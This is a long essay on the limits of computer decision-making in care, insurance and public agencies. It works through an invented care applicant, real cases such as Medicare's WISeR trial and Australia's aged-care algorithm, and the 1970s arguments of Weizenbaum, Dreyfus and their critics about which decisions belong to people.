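# The limits of computational decision-making in healthcare, education and government, and the loss of human agency

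## How a decision is automated, and what discretion, accountability and agency mean

Hospitals, health insurers, schools, universities and public agencies use computers to make decisions about individual people, such as whether an insurer will pay for a spinal injection, which applicants a medical school should consider, and how much help at home a frail widow may have. Sometimes the computer's result takes effect without anyone looking at it, and sometimes an official or clinician signs it first, with varying freedom to change it. Computer scientists, philosophers and government auditors have argued since the 1970s about which of these decisions a computer should make, and under what conditions.

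An automated decision is one that a computer makes about a person using data, whether or not a human signs it. Decision support is a computer's recommendation or score that a person should weigh before deciding. The two are easy to confuse because a signature doesn't show whether the human or the computer made the decision.

### The decision as a chain

An automated decision has six steps. Someone collects facts about a person, and those facts become a category or a score. A rule or threshold then determines the outcome. The agency, hospital or school acts on the outcome, notifies the person and, if its procedures provide for it, hears an appeal.

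A computer can be involved in any of these steps. At the first, a program may draw records from another agency's files or only supply the form. Even the form limits the decision, because facts it has no box for are not passed on. The computer can then add up the answers, apply the cut-off, release or block a payment, print the letter and sort the appeals. Asking which steps people still carry out is usually more informative than asking whether "the algorithm" decided.

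Changing the score or the cut-off can alter people's lives even when nothing about them has changed. On 1 October 2024, Missouri's health department revised the scoring algorithm that determines who qualifies for publicly funded help with washing, dressing and medicines at home. In KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024), a department spokesperson said that nearly 8,000 people could lose that help over the following year. Legal-aid lawyers had already identified one of them, a 70-year-old woman who received 40 hours of paid help a week.

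### Fixed rules, scoring models and language models

Three kinds of program are used to automate decisions, and each leaves different decisions to the official who uses it. An invented applicant for care, Mrs Alder, can illustrate the differences. She is 81, lives alone, has fallen twice this year and needs help with bathing and dressing. Her daughter lives ten minutes away. The assessor who visits Mrs Alder notices that she has also begun to leave the gas on. The agency grants either 7 or 14 hours of care a week.

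Under fixed rules, officials write out in advance what counts and for how much. The agency's table gives 3 points for help with bathing, 2 for help with dressing, 2 for falls and 1 for living alone, and anyone with 9 points or more receives 14 hours. Mrs Alder has 8, so she gets 7 hours. The gas does not count, because the table gives points for memory loss only with a specialist's diagnosis. A clerk could do all this by hand, and Mrs Alder's daughter can redo the sum and find the line that denied her mother the extra hours. The assessor has some discretion at the start, when she judges whether a woman who can manage a shirt but not stockings "needs help with dressing". After that she can change the result only if the rules give her an override, the power to depart from the computer's output, and only whoever writes the table can change the points.

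The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge, used rules of this sort. The legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, reports two drawbacks: specialists had to supply all the knowledge, which took time and money, and the logical rules did not always fit a world in which most things come in degrees. Mrs Alder's missing point is a small example of the second drawback.

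A scoring model replaces the handwritten table with a formula fitted to past cases. Suppose the agency has 20,000 old files, each with an assessor's answers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the number of hours *y* that an official granted. The model predicts

*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

and a computer finds the constant *b* and the weights *w* that make the sum of (*y* − *ŷ*)² over all the old files as small as possible. Say the constant comes out at 2.0, with 3.1 for help with bathing, 1.6 for dressing, 1.2 for falls, 2.0 for living alone and −2.4 for a daughter nearby. Mrs Alder's score is 7.5. The agency has set its cut-off at 9, so she again gets 7 hours. Without the daughter she would have scored 9.9 and received 14.

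In the old files, officials had given fewer hours to women with family close by, and the formula reproduces that pattern even though nobody wrote a rule against daughters. It predicts the hours officials granted, which may differ from the hours people needed. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts a similar case at a British medical school in the 1980s. The school had far more applicants than places, so it developed a program to help sort them, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

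In this version, Mrs Alder's assessor can still correct an answer, and she can override the score if the agency lets her. But no person chose the −2.4, so she has no one to argue with about it. To remove it, the agency must drop the question or fit the formula again on different files. Many models produced by machine learning, the general name for programs that find patterns in example data, are harder to challenge because they have no short list of weights for anyone to read.

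A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for instance by opening files or sending letters. A language model's summary of the assessor's visit notes might well mention the gas, which is a real advantage over the table and the formula, since neither had a place for it. The model could also draft a recommendation of 14 hours, with reasons. The assessor can rewrite any of it if she goes back to the notes, but a fluent draft gives her less reason to do so. An agent could then grant the hours, book the carer and write to Mrs Alder, in which case the assessor can change only what the agency has arranged to hold back for her. Checking is also harder, because a second run on the same file may produce a different result, and the reasons the model gives may not describe how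 it produced the recommendation.

### Computers in the offices, hospitals and classrooms of the 1970s

Government computers in the 1970s mostly applied fixed rules at high speed. *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (1976), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, identified 128 federal computer applications that together started more than 1.7 billion actions a year without human review. Thirty-five of them released every action unreviewed, and another 42 released at least nine in ten that way. Most were built for "management by exception", in which the program sends selected cases, such as payments above a set sum, to a person and lets the rest through. One application paid more than 185,000 veterans in apprenticeships and other job training, at a rate that should have fallen every six months as their wages rose.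 Internal auditors found that 22 of the 121 forms they tested lacked the code that triggered the reductions. The software did not check for the missing code, so it kept paying the highest rate, with potential overpayments of $700,000.

In hospitals and classrooms, the use of computers was more experimental than routine. Researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using rules supplied by specialists, and the University of Illinois ran PLATO, a network of terminals that gave students lessons and marked their answers. Critics wrote then because computers were already acting on a large scale and were starting to be used for work that people thought of as judgment. GAO worried mainly about waste. It found that the government had no overall policy for unreviewed computer actions and that internal audits were sporadic or absent. In the same year, Joseph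 Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which raised an objection that would apply even if every program worked.

### Medicare and Australian home care in 2026

Since January 2026 Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and people with disabilities, has run a six-state trial named WISeR, in which private technology companies check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's coverage criteria. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the process. A doctor sends the diagnosis, visit notes, test results and treatment history to the company, which normally answers within three days, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient. CMS wants requests approved automatically wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise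 must review any refusal. The doctor can then resubmit the request as many times as she likes and ask to discuss the case with a reviewer. If she treats the patient and Medicare denies the claim, either she or the patient can appeal. She can also skip the request, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

This is management by exception again, with refusal as the exception. The companies earn a share of the savings from their reviews, which gives them a reason to refuse, but CMS audits them and cuts their pay for wrong refusals. Researchers have since compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to baseline and the other listed services by 19.5 percent. Hannah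 Neprash, one of the researchers, said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the software, because doctors elsewhere did not have to ask permission at all.

In Australia's home care system, an official formally approves a funding level that the official cannot change. An assessor interviews the older person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests for use as needed. An algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. According to internal papers in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*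 (2026), an official called an assessment delegate approves access to care and sets the level. The law requires the delegate to follow the prescribed method, which for home support is the algorithm. Guidance for November 2025 onward allows overrides for residential care and for short-term programs such as end-of-life care, but tells assessors not to use the override to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. If Mrs Alder were assessed in Australia, her assessor could take great care over the answers but could not change the level they produced.

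The same papers contain a review by Taylor Fry, a firm the department hired to examine data from 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial of the questionnaire. The firm mainly judged whether the data suited a classification that would run alongside funding assessments. It said the possibility of leaving the final funding decision to a human was both an important consideration in its opinion and a limitation of that opinion. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to make the final decision without a human.

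Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that the department says the algorithm is rules-based and involves no machine learning. The department's own talking points also describe the algorithm as built on data from over 22,000 assessments. Both can be true, because the rules don't change during an assessment but past cases helped to shape them. This puts the system somewhere between Mrs Alder's table and her formula.

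Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called the department's implementation unreasonable and recommended changing the law so that assessors could override mistaken results. He did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

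### Discretion, accountability and agency

Discretion is an official's or professional's authority, within the rules, to judge a case on its particulars. The Australian assessor has discretion while she fills in the questionnaire and loses most of it once the algorithm runs.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can face a sanction for it and must correct it if it is wrong. A system can meet one of these requirements without the others. CMS can sanction a WISeR company by penalizing it or removing it from the program. The program is weaker on explanation. Critics in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* object that the companies' proprietary tools keep doctors from seeing how the software evaluates a claim. In Australia every decision has a delegate, but the delegate cannot correct a wrong funding level, and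 the department published some of the calculation rules only on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch.

Agency is a person's capacity to form a judgment and act on it. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Swarup (2025) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which an agent chooses her own goals and makes effective plans to reach them. Swarup then asks how an adversary could take that away. The adversary could block her actions, disrupt her planning or steer what she wants. He could also convince her that her goals are out of reach, undermine her ability to tell true from false, or leave her with only bad options. All of this can also happen without an adversary. Swarup counts automation bias, the uncritical use of a computer's advice, as damage to planning. Swarup adds that tools extend agency when they widen what a person can think through and do.

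Most of these decisions affect the agency of two people, the professional who decides and the person whose case it is. When WISeR refuses an injection, the doctor loses the power to act on a clinical judgment. University of Washington doctors make this complaint in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026). The patient is left with worse options, whether or not the doctor's judgment is right. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who used to drive two and a half hours to the clinic each quarter for his epidural. Under WISeR he had to make the trip twice to get one injection, and when the clinic asked him to come a third time, for paperwork, he did not go.

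A gain for the professional can be a loss for the person the decision affects, and vice versa. A doctor with complete discretion may leave the patient no say. The published points table takes judgment away from Mrs Alder's assessor but gives Mrs Alder a sum she can check and a rule she can cite on appeal. People who defend human judgment against computers often mean the professional's judgment, and they still need to show that it benefits the patient, pupil or claimant.

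These disputes have produced four views of what computers should decide. The first is that some decisions belong to people, however well a program performs. The second is that individual cases do not fit rules and categories, so something about each case is lost before any threshold is applied. The third, more practical view is that each decision should go to whichever decides better, human or machine. The fourth is that a computer may advise, but a person must make the decision and answer for it.

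## The view that some decisions should never be given to a computer

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the case for keeping some decisions away from computers altogether. He had worked at General Electric in the 1950s on a system that processed paper checks for the Bank of America, and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he granted that computers have many good uses, as Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) points out. But he thought that only people should attempt certain acts of thought, "however intelligent machines may be made to be". His main examples were the work of judges and psychiatrists, which he came to through a program he had written.

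### ELIZA and machine psychotherapy

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s to hold typed conversations in English. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that the program scanned a sentence from left to right and checked each word against a list of keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. It then applied a rule for the highest-ranking keyword, which split the sentence into parts and rearranged them as a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I", for example, because people who say "everybody" are usually thinking of someone in particular, so ELIZA would ask whom the user had in mind. In an exchange printed in Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, and the program returned her sentence with the pronouns swapped. When it had nothing to reflect back, it used stock phrases such as "please go on", according to 99% Invisible's *The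 ELIZA Effect*.

The most famous version imitated a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines* that the patient therefore supplied all the context and knowledge.

The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists the reactions to Weizenbaum's program that shocked him. Users wanted to talk to it in private, and one woman asked him to leave the room. Therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed he had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. He later wrote that brief contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

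ELIZA does show that feeling understood is poor evidence of being understood, since Weizenbaum wrote the program and knew how simple it was. He had less reason to call the users deluded. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford geneticist Lederberg asked whether they were confused, or whether many of them found the dialogue useful while knowing they were at best talking to themselves. The users' requests for privacy fit either explanation, because people also want privacy when they write a diary.

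Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist with his own Doctor program, thought that automating therapy might improve treatment, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, which mentions patients in state psychiatric hospitals. Angus describes a wider hope that electronic therapy could efficiently treat far more patients than the available professionals could see.

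The shortage of therapists is the best argument for Colby's plan, because for a hospital patient who would otherwise see nobody, the alternative to a program is no treatment. Weizenbaum agreed that psychotherapy had its place, but he opposed machines giving it, however many patients went without. He expected the harm to spread beyond the patients, to everyone's idea of what a person is. Anyone who shares his view has to accept that some people will go untreated when a machine could have treated them, which is a lot to accept on the basis of a prediction about culture.

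Sandvig (2015), in *What I'm Reading This Week*, wrote that this debate had passed by. Therapy chatbots have since revived it.

### Judgment, calculation and choice

Weizenbaum took the contrast in his subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, partly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the makers of government policy "did not judge; they calculated". The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes one of his examples. During the Vietnam War, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They looked for a better means to the same end without questioning the end. Weizenbaum called this kind of thinking instrumental reason.

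Joseph Weizenbaum didn't think a computer's output deserved the word "judgment". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which he says that logic alone produces a computer's decision, so it could have only one outcome. He also wrote that instrumental reason can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing".

Mrs Alder's care agency shows roughly what he meant. Its formula gives her the smaller number of hours because she scores below the cut-off. Someone chose that cut-off and could have set it lower. Choosing it well meant asking what the agency owes frail people who live alone, and Mrs Alder's daughter can ask for the answer. Random variation in a language model's output isn't choice either. Weizenbaum had already noted that computers can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being.

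This distinction supports less than Weizenbaum wanted. It gives a reason for people to choose the goals and the cut-offs, but no reason yet for a person to apply them in every case. Angus also found that Weizenbaum explained calculation and its defects but never described judgment fully enough for a reader to see how it would do better. Without that description, Angus thought, the appeal to judgment came close to "an empty faith in an undefined other".

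### An alien intelligence

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of the courtroom and the clinic mainly because he thought an intelligence is shaped by its experience. People learn what they know by living as human beings, a process he called socialization. A computer could also learn from experience, but its experience would necessarily differ from a person's. He concluded that its intelligence would always be alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs".

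Several reviewers took this to mean that there was a limit to how intelligent computers could become. John McCarthy, who led Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, listed as one of the book's main points that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Lederberg thought Weizenbaum was predicting that no machine would ever come close to human creative imagination. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had written on page 210 that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. On page 198 he had warned against using present ignorance to argue that computers can't do something. According to Front Porch Republic, he was also willing to imagine a computer with a sense of itself, and even to consider it a kind of animal.

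So gains in capability since 1976 do not by themselves refute him. He could keep his view even if a program outscored every psychiatrist on a licensing exam. A program's failures don't support him either. He needs to show that something is wrong with the grounds on which a machine decides, or with what happens to people when a machine decides about them.

### "Not now" and "never"

On page 227 of the book, Weizenbaum makes two different claims, which Berry's *Judging Computation* quotes together. The first is that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The second is that, since nobody yet has a way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

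The claim about wisdom is conditional. It would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer, and researchers may still try to build one. Until then, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to hand over the task, and a better test score would not be enough, because intelligence and wisdom are different things. The claim about unacceptable bases is absolute. It applies to future computers as well as present ones, even if their decisions are correct.

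These claims are hard to reconcile. If computers necessarily decide on unacceptable grounds, making them wise would change nothing, and Weizenbaum had no need to write "now". He could reply that wisdom requires living a human life, so computers will never have it and the ban will be permanent. But his argument would then depend entirely on the claim about socialization, which is much more contestable than the "elementary insight" he presented.

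A guilty defendant convicted by a judge's coin toss has a grievance even though the verdict is correct, which shows why someone might hold the absolute claim. Most programs differ from a coin because their results depend on facts about the case, but some use grounds that nobody should accept. The British medical school's biased program would have been wrong even if it had admitted the best students. Mrs Alder's points table is harder to condemn because people wrote it, can defend each line in public, and might accept it for their own mothers. "Always and necessarily" therefore looks too strong for fixed rules, but more plausible for a system whose grounds nobody chose or can state.

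### Buchanan's two premises

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to reduce the book's 280 pages to an argument that readers could check. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, gives two premises and a conclusion, in substance as follows:

- P1: Treating people as less than whole persons, or causing others to do so, is wrong.
- P2: Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must leave out whatever language cannot describe.
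- P3: Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan's counterexample to P1 is voting. Ballot counters treat every voter as an anonymous unit, and they should, because it would be scandalous for them to weigh each voter's character and circumstances.

Weizenbaum did not answer this. In a September 1976 message about the planned Stanford memo that would collect the reviews, he told Buchanan that the review was deep enough to deserve a careful reply, but that he would not find time to write one (Weizenbaum, 1976). He had already given up the literal reading of P1 that April, in his response to McCarthy. He accepted there that everyone has to be clinical about other people in many situations, and that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance. He asked only that the surgeon still see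 the patient, at some level, as a whole person, and that nobody force or encourage the patient to see himself as a mere object.

A secret ballot passes that test easily, so Buchanan's objection does not refute the narrower P1. Narrowing P1 also makes it depend on facts about how people come to see themselves. Weizenbaum had no study of patients to support his "fear" that machine therapy would make them see themselves as objects.

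The problem with P2 is the word "fully". No psychiatrist fully understands a patient, so if a decision required full understanding, people couldn't make it either. If P2 means only that computers understand less than a competent professional does, it may well be true. But a later program could make it false, so it can't justify an absolute ban.

The premises also do not fully establish P3. A clerk who adds up Mrs Alder's points correctly and politely understands very little about her, but it would be odd to say that he has treated her as less than a whole person. Buchanan avoids this problem by restricting P3 to tasks that require understanding and empathy. The conclusion is then hard to deny, but people can still disagree about which tasks those are.

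Buchanan warned that the view could be taken so far that even the worst human decision-maker would be considered better qualified than the best possible program. Weizenbaum would presumably have replaced a bad judge with a better one. As with Colby's hospital patients, that answer works only where better people are available. Buchanan preferred the policy of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wanted to give people and computers the things that belong to each. Buchanan also wanted managers to understand their programs and be able to override them. Wiener's policy is more practical than a ban, but it doesn't determine which tasks belong to people and which to computers either.

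### The exchange with McCarthy

The argument with McCarthy, in the spring of 1976, was much angrier. McCarthy had connected the book with "new left" politics, which Weizenbaum called "argument by irrelevant political association". McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, agreed to drop the sentence unless he could put the point more clearly. The two men traded insults, but they also had some real disagreements about machine decisions, and at least one that was smaller than it looked.

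McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. By that definition, machine therapy that left patients thinking of themselves as objects would not be a cure either, and McCarthy would have had to reject it. Weizenbaum used "cure" just as broadly when he said he could not see how a machine could cure anyone in a sufficiently full sense.

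McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed mainly about how to find out whether a computer therapist does harm. McCarthy assumed the usual medical precautions, with tests for efficacy and side effects. Weizenbaum thought that putting a machine in the therapist's place was necessarily damaging. McCarthy was right that tests could detect harm to patients, because researchers can ask them how they see themselves before and after treatment. But a trial of a few hundred patients would not detect a slow change in what a society thinks a person is, so it could not settle Weizenbaum's larger worry.

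McCarthy said there was no program he would support for treating people, and that even work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until researchers understood mental processes better. So in 1976 both men would have kept such programs out of hospitals, but they disagreed about research. McCarthy took Weizenbaum to be calling all work toward computer psychiatry "obscene", and asked how a poor graduate student in artificial intelligence could be sure of avoiding obscenity.

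McCarthy also thought that Weizenbaum blamed rationality for other people's mistakes. If the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, critics should attack the assumptions. This is good advice when someone can state the mistake and fix it, as with the missing code on the veterans' forms. It doesn't help much with the landmines, because the scientists who proposed them may have had every fact right. Weizenbaum had told McCarthy that the book's main point, so far as it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world, whether science, religion or the computer metaphor, is enough to understand it.

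Weizenbaum asked McCarthy how he knew that his children were his own, and whether science had told him. McCarthy conceded that he had misstated his claim and revised it to say that science is the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, including knowledge about human behavior. He added that in some areas present theories may be worse than unguided common sense. Anyone who defends a nurse's or a teacher's judgment against a model can cite this concession, but they would have to show that it applies in the area in question.

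Weizenbaum claimed that computers are alien because their experience differs from that of humans. McCarthy replied that people who are deaf, mute and blind have very different experience from other people, but develop surprisingly similar views of the world. This counterexample refutes any simple version of Weizenbaum's claim.

A defender can answer that people who cannot see or hear still have human bodies, get hungry and frightened, and grow up among other people. The jacket of Weizenbaum's book, as reproduced by the bookseller BookPine, quotes him on the problems that arise from a person's "unique biological and emotional needs". Lederberg disliked much of the book but found this part persuasive. He wrote that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human, or "of having shared love". He wanted the same test applied to people trusted with ethical leadership.

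That answer seems to me to save the claim, at the price of making it narrower.

 

Defenders of this view have to say which differences in experience matter. Language models make that harder, since they have had no body and no childhood but have learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had both. McCarthy's example doesn't show that reading about a human life can replace living one, because the people in his example had lived one.

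### A technical objection and a historical one

Benjamin Kuipers, who worked in MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, agreed with Weizenbaum that computers should not serve as judges or psychiatrists, but did not rely on Weizenbaum's moral claim. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) expected "an enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He wrote that social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture a professional and a client need to share. In his view, a computer that shares too little is the wrong choice for the job on technical grounds.

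Kuipers's version has the advantage of being testable. It would allow a computer to decide if the computer shared enough of the culture, and it would disqualify a human judge who knows nothing about how the defendants in front of her live. Weizenbaum's absolute claim has none of these consequences, and a reader who finds them reasonable probably holds Kuipers's conditional view.

Lederberg disputed Weizenbaum's prediction that successful thinking machines would lead people to treat one another as mere machines. He thought this fear was colored by Weizenbaum's experience of fleeing Nazi Germany with his parents at 13. Lederberg replied that the most savage tyrannies in history, including Nazism, had never doubted that human beings possess a special life force, but thought their own people had more than an equal share of it. This is a fair point against the idea that belief in human uniqueness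 protects anyone, but it doesn't show that seeing people as machines is harmless. Kuipers, who was friendlier to the research, agreed that it would be bad to encourage the belief that man is "only a machine".

Lederberg also proposed judging machine therapy by evidence of whether it helped and was worth the money. He was skeptical but would not rule it out, because therapy depends mostly on the patient's own effort, and a machine might help as a book does. He also compared computer-assisted teaching to a book. The comparison fits a program that someone uses to think through her own troubles, or one that gives a pupil practice lessons. It doesn't fit a program that decides whether to commit her to a hospital or admit the pupil to a school, because they can't put such a decision aside as they could a book.

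### Which decisions would be off limits

In Buchanan's summary, Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce computer projects that attack life itself, projects that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Buchanan objected that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. Weizenbaum said that he was not asking others to adopt these criteria, only to find the courage to say no when an inner voice told them that an act was wrong. Buchanan replied that other people cannot hear a scientist's inner voice, so they are little safer for knowing that the scientist has consulted it.

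Weizenbaum suggested that some refusals need no explanation, which is a serious problem for a rule about public decisions. A scientist can turn down a project without explaining why, but a legislature that bans computer judges has to give reasons to the people who would have preferred one.

He later gave computer scientists a minimal rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". McCarthy had already said much the same, and hardly anyone would disagree. But the rule does not keep computers out of courts or clinics, because it is not wrong for people to judge cases and treat patients.

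The criterion about respect and understanding is the most useful of the three for hospitals, schools and agencies. It identifies decisions in which another person's attention is part of what someone is owed. Spero similarly argued in *Thoughts on computerized psychotherapy* that computers might acquire some of a therapist's intellectual skills but not empathy or sympathy. On this reading, a patient whose treatment depends on empathy loses something when a program takes over, even if his symptoms improve. There is no such loss when a program pays a veteran the correct training allowance, because he was owed only the money.

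Many decisions fall between these cases. Adding up Mrs Alder's points takes no wisdom, and a computer makes fewer mistakes at it than a clerk. But the assessor who visited her kitchen had to notice the gas and understand what it meant for a woman living alone.

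## The view that individual cases do not fit rules and categories

Mrs Alder's assessor noticed the gas although the form had no question about it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that digital computers lacked this ability to see that an unlisted fact matters. Unlike Weizenbaum, Dreyfus put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become, so later advances in computing can count against his argument in a way they can't against Weizenbaum's.

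### Relevance and the racing bet

Dreyfus's main example, which he developed with the philosopher Charles Taylor, is a bet on a horse race. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Dreyfus conceded that a program restricted to those facts might assess horses' chances better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey's mother may have died the day before. A bettor who reads about the death in the newspaper sees at once that it could affect the race.

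A program of the time would have needed a stored fact, that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, and a way to find it when choosing a horse to bet on. Nobody would have filed that fact under betting, because it bears on an endless number of other matters. The program could instead check everything it knows about the jockey, including irrelevant facts such as his second cousin's election as dogcatcher, but it would never finish. If it skipped some facts to save time, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

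Dreyfus didn't think more rules would help, because someone has to apply them. Mrs Alder's table gives a point for living alone. If a grandson sleeps at her house four nights a week, the agency can add a rule about grandsons, but then it needs another about what counts as a night. Dreyfus took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the argument that rules for applying rules have no natural end. People stop when the meaning is clear enough for their purpose. A computer can't stop that way, so it has to start from data that need no interpretation, and Dreyfus doubted that human situations come in that form. He criticized John McCarthy for treating "being at home" as a physical state. A man can be at home when he is in his backyard, and he can be inside a house he owns but not at home because he hasn't moved in yet.

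Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. This is a good objection to Dreyfus's forecast about computers, but a weaker one to his point about rules, which any clerk with a difficult case can confirm. An agency can still accommodate that point by letting the assessor interpret "lives alone" and the computer calculate the result.

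### Systems analysis and large models

Governments meanwhile placed a similar trust in explicit models for whole social programs. Systems analysts built a quantitative model of a problem and used it to compare options. Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, criticized the method to an audience of computer scientists in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (1968). In *Futurology and the future of systems analysis* (1972), a chapter of her book on public policy, she concluded that the techniques of systems analysis did not suit "essentially human and social" problems.

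Quade (1969), a supporter of the systems approach, accepted part of this view. In *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*, he wrote that the approach had succeeded in commerce, industry and defense, where problems and goals are limited and authority is centralized. He thought it needed reform before it would be useful in government. A welfare office, for example, has several goals, and its clients, staff and funders may rank them differently.

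City planners tried adding the missing particulars to their models. In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), Douglass Lee blamed the models' limited success on the amount of data they needed and on a complexity that their intended users could not understand. The same trade-off applies to a care form. A form with 400 questions might cover the gas, but it would take all day to fill in, and Mrs Alder's daughter could no longer redo the sum.

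### From the caseworker to the designer

In most public decisions, the official who meets the person is the one who takes the particulars of the case into account. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy. Legislators write general rules, front-line officials decide what those rules mean for each person, and the public experiences the sum of those decisions as the policy. If Mrs Alder's assessor always counts trouble with stockings as needing help with dressing, she has in effect set the agency's policy on that question. Lipsky thought managers could not get rid of this discretion but could bring it into line with public purposes.

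Software designers seemed to have eliminated the discretion of street-level officials, which managers had been unable to do. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described large public agencies where these officials had vanished from some areas and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Discretion had moved to the analysts and designers, because somebody still had to decide, for example, what the program would count as help with dressing.

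After this move, the designer decides once for everybody, before meeting any of the people concerned. Two women who both struggle with stockings get equal treatment, but nobody in the office can respond when one of them also leaves the gas on. Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had almost perfected how the law is carried out. They also asked who would control the designers' discretion and how agencies could guarantee fairness in difficult cases. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the analysis to agencies that use data science, where designers also choose which old cases the system learns from and what it predicts. An outsider would find these choices harder to locate than a line in a table.

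Designers also work for organizations with their own interests. Rob Kling, a computer scientist, studied a client-tracking system shared by several welfare agencies in a city he called Riverville. The system was meant to help the agencies coordinate services and refer clients to one another, and the press had held it up as an example of how computers could make welfare more efficient. In *Automated welfare client-tracking and service integration*, Kling (1978) found that its main effect was to make the agencies look better to their funders rather than run better, which made it a success for the administrators who had to win grants. He attributed this to the combination of the technology and the demands on the agencies.

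This was one system in one city, but Kraemer and Kling, in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion about American local governments' investments in computing. The evidence supported the view that computers were serving political elites and reinforcing the existing distribution of benefits, rather than bringing new services and a fairer distribution. This suggests that a form may omit a detail of a particular case because the people who paid for the form had no use for that detail, even if it would have been easy to include.

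### Decisions based on predictions about individuals

The modern version of the argument concerns scoring models. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, where someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. Mrs Alder's points table does not meet this definition, but a model that set her hours by predicting whether she would enter a nursing home within a year would.

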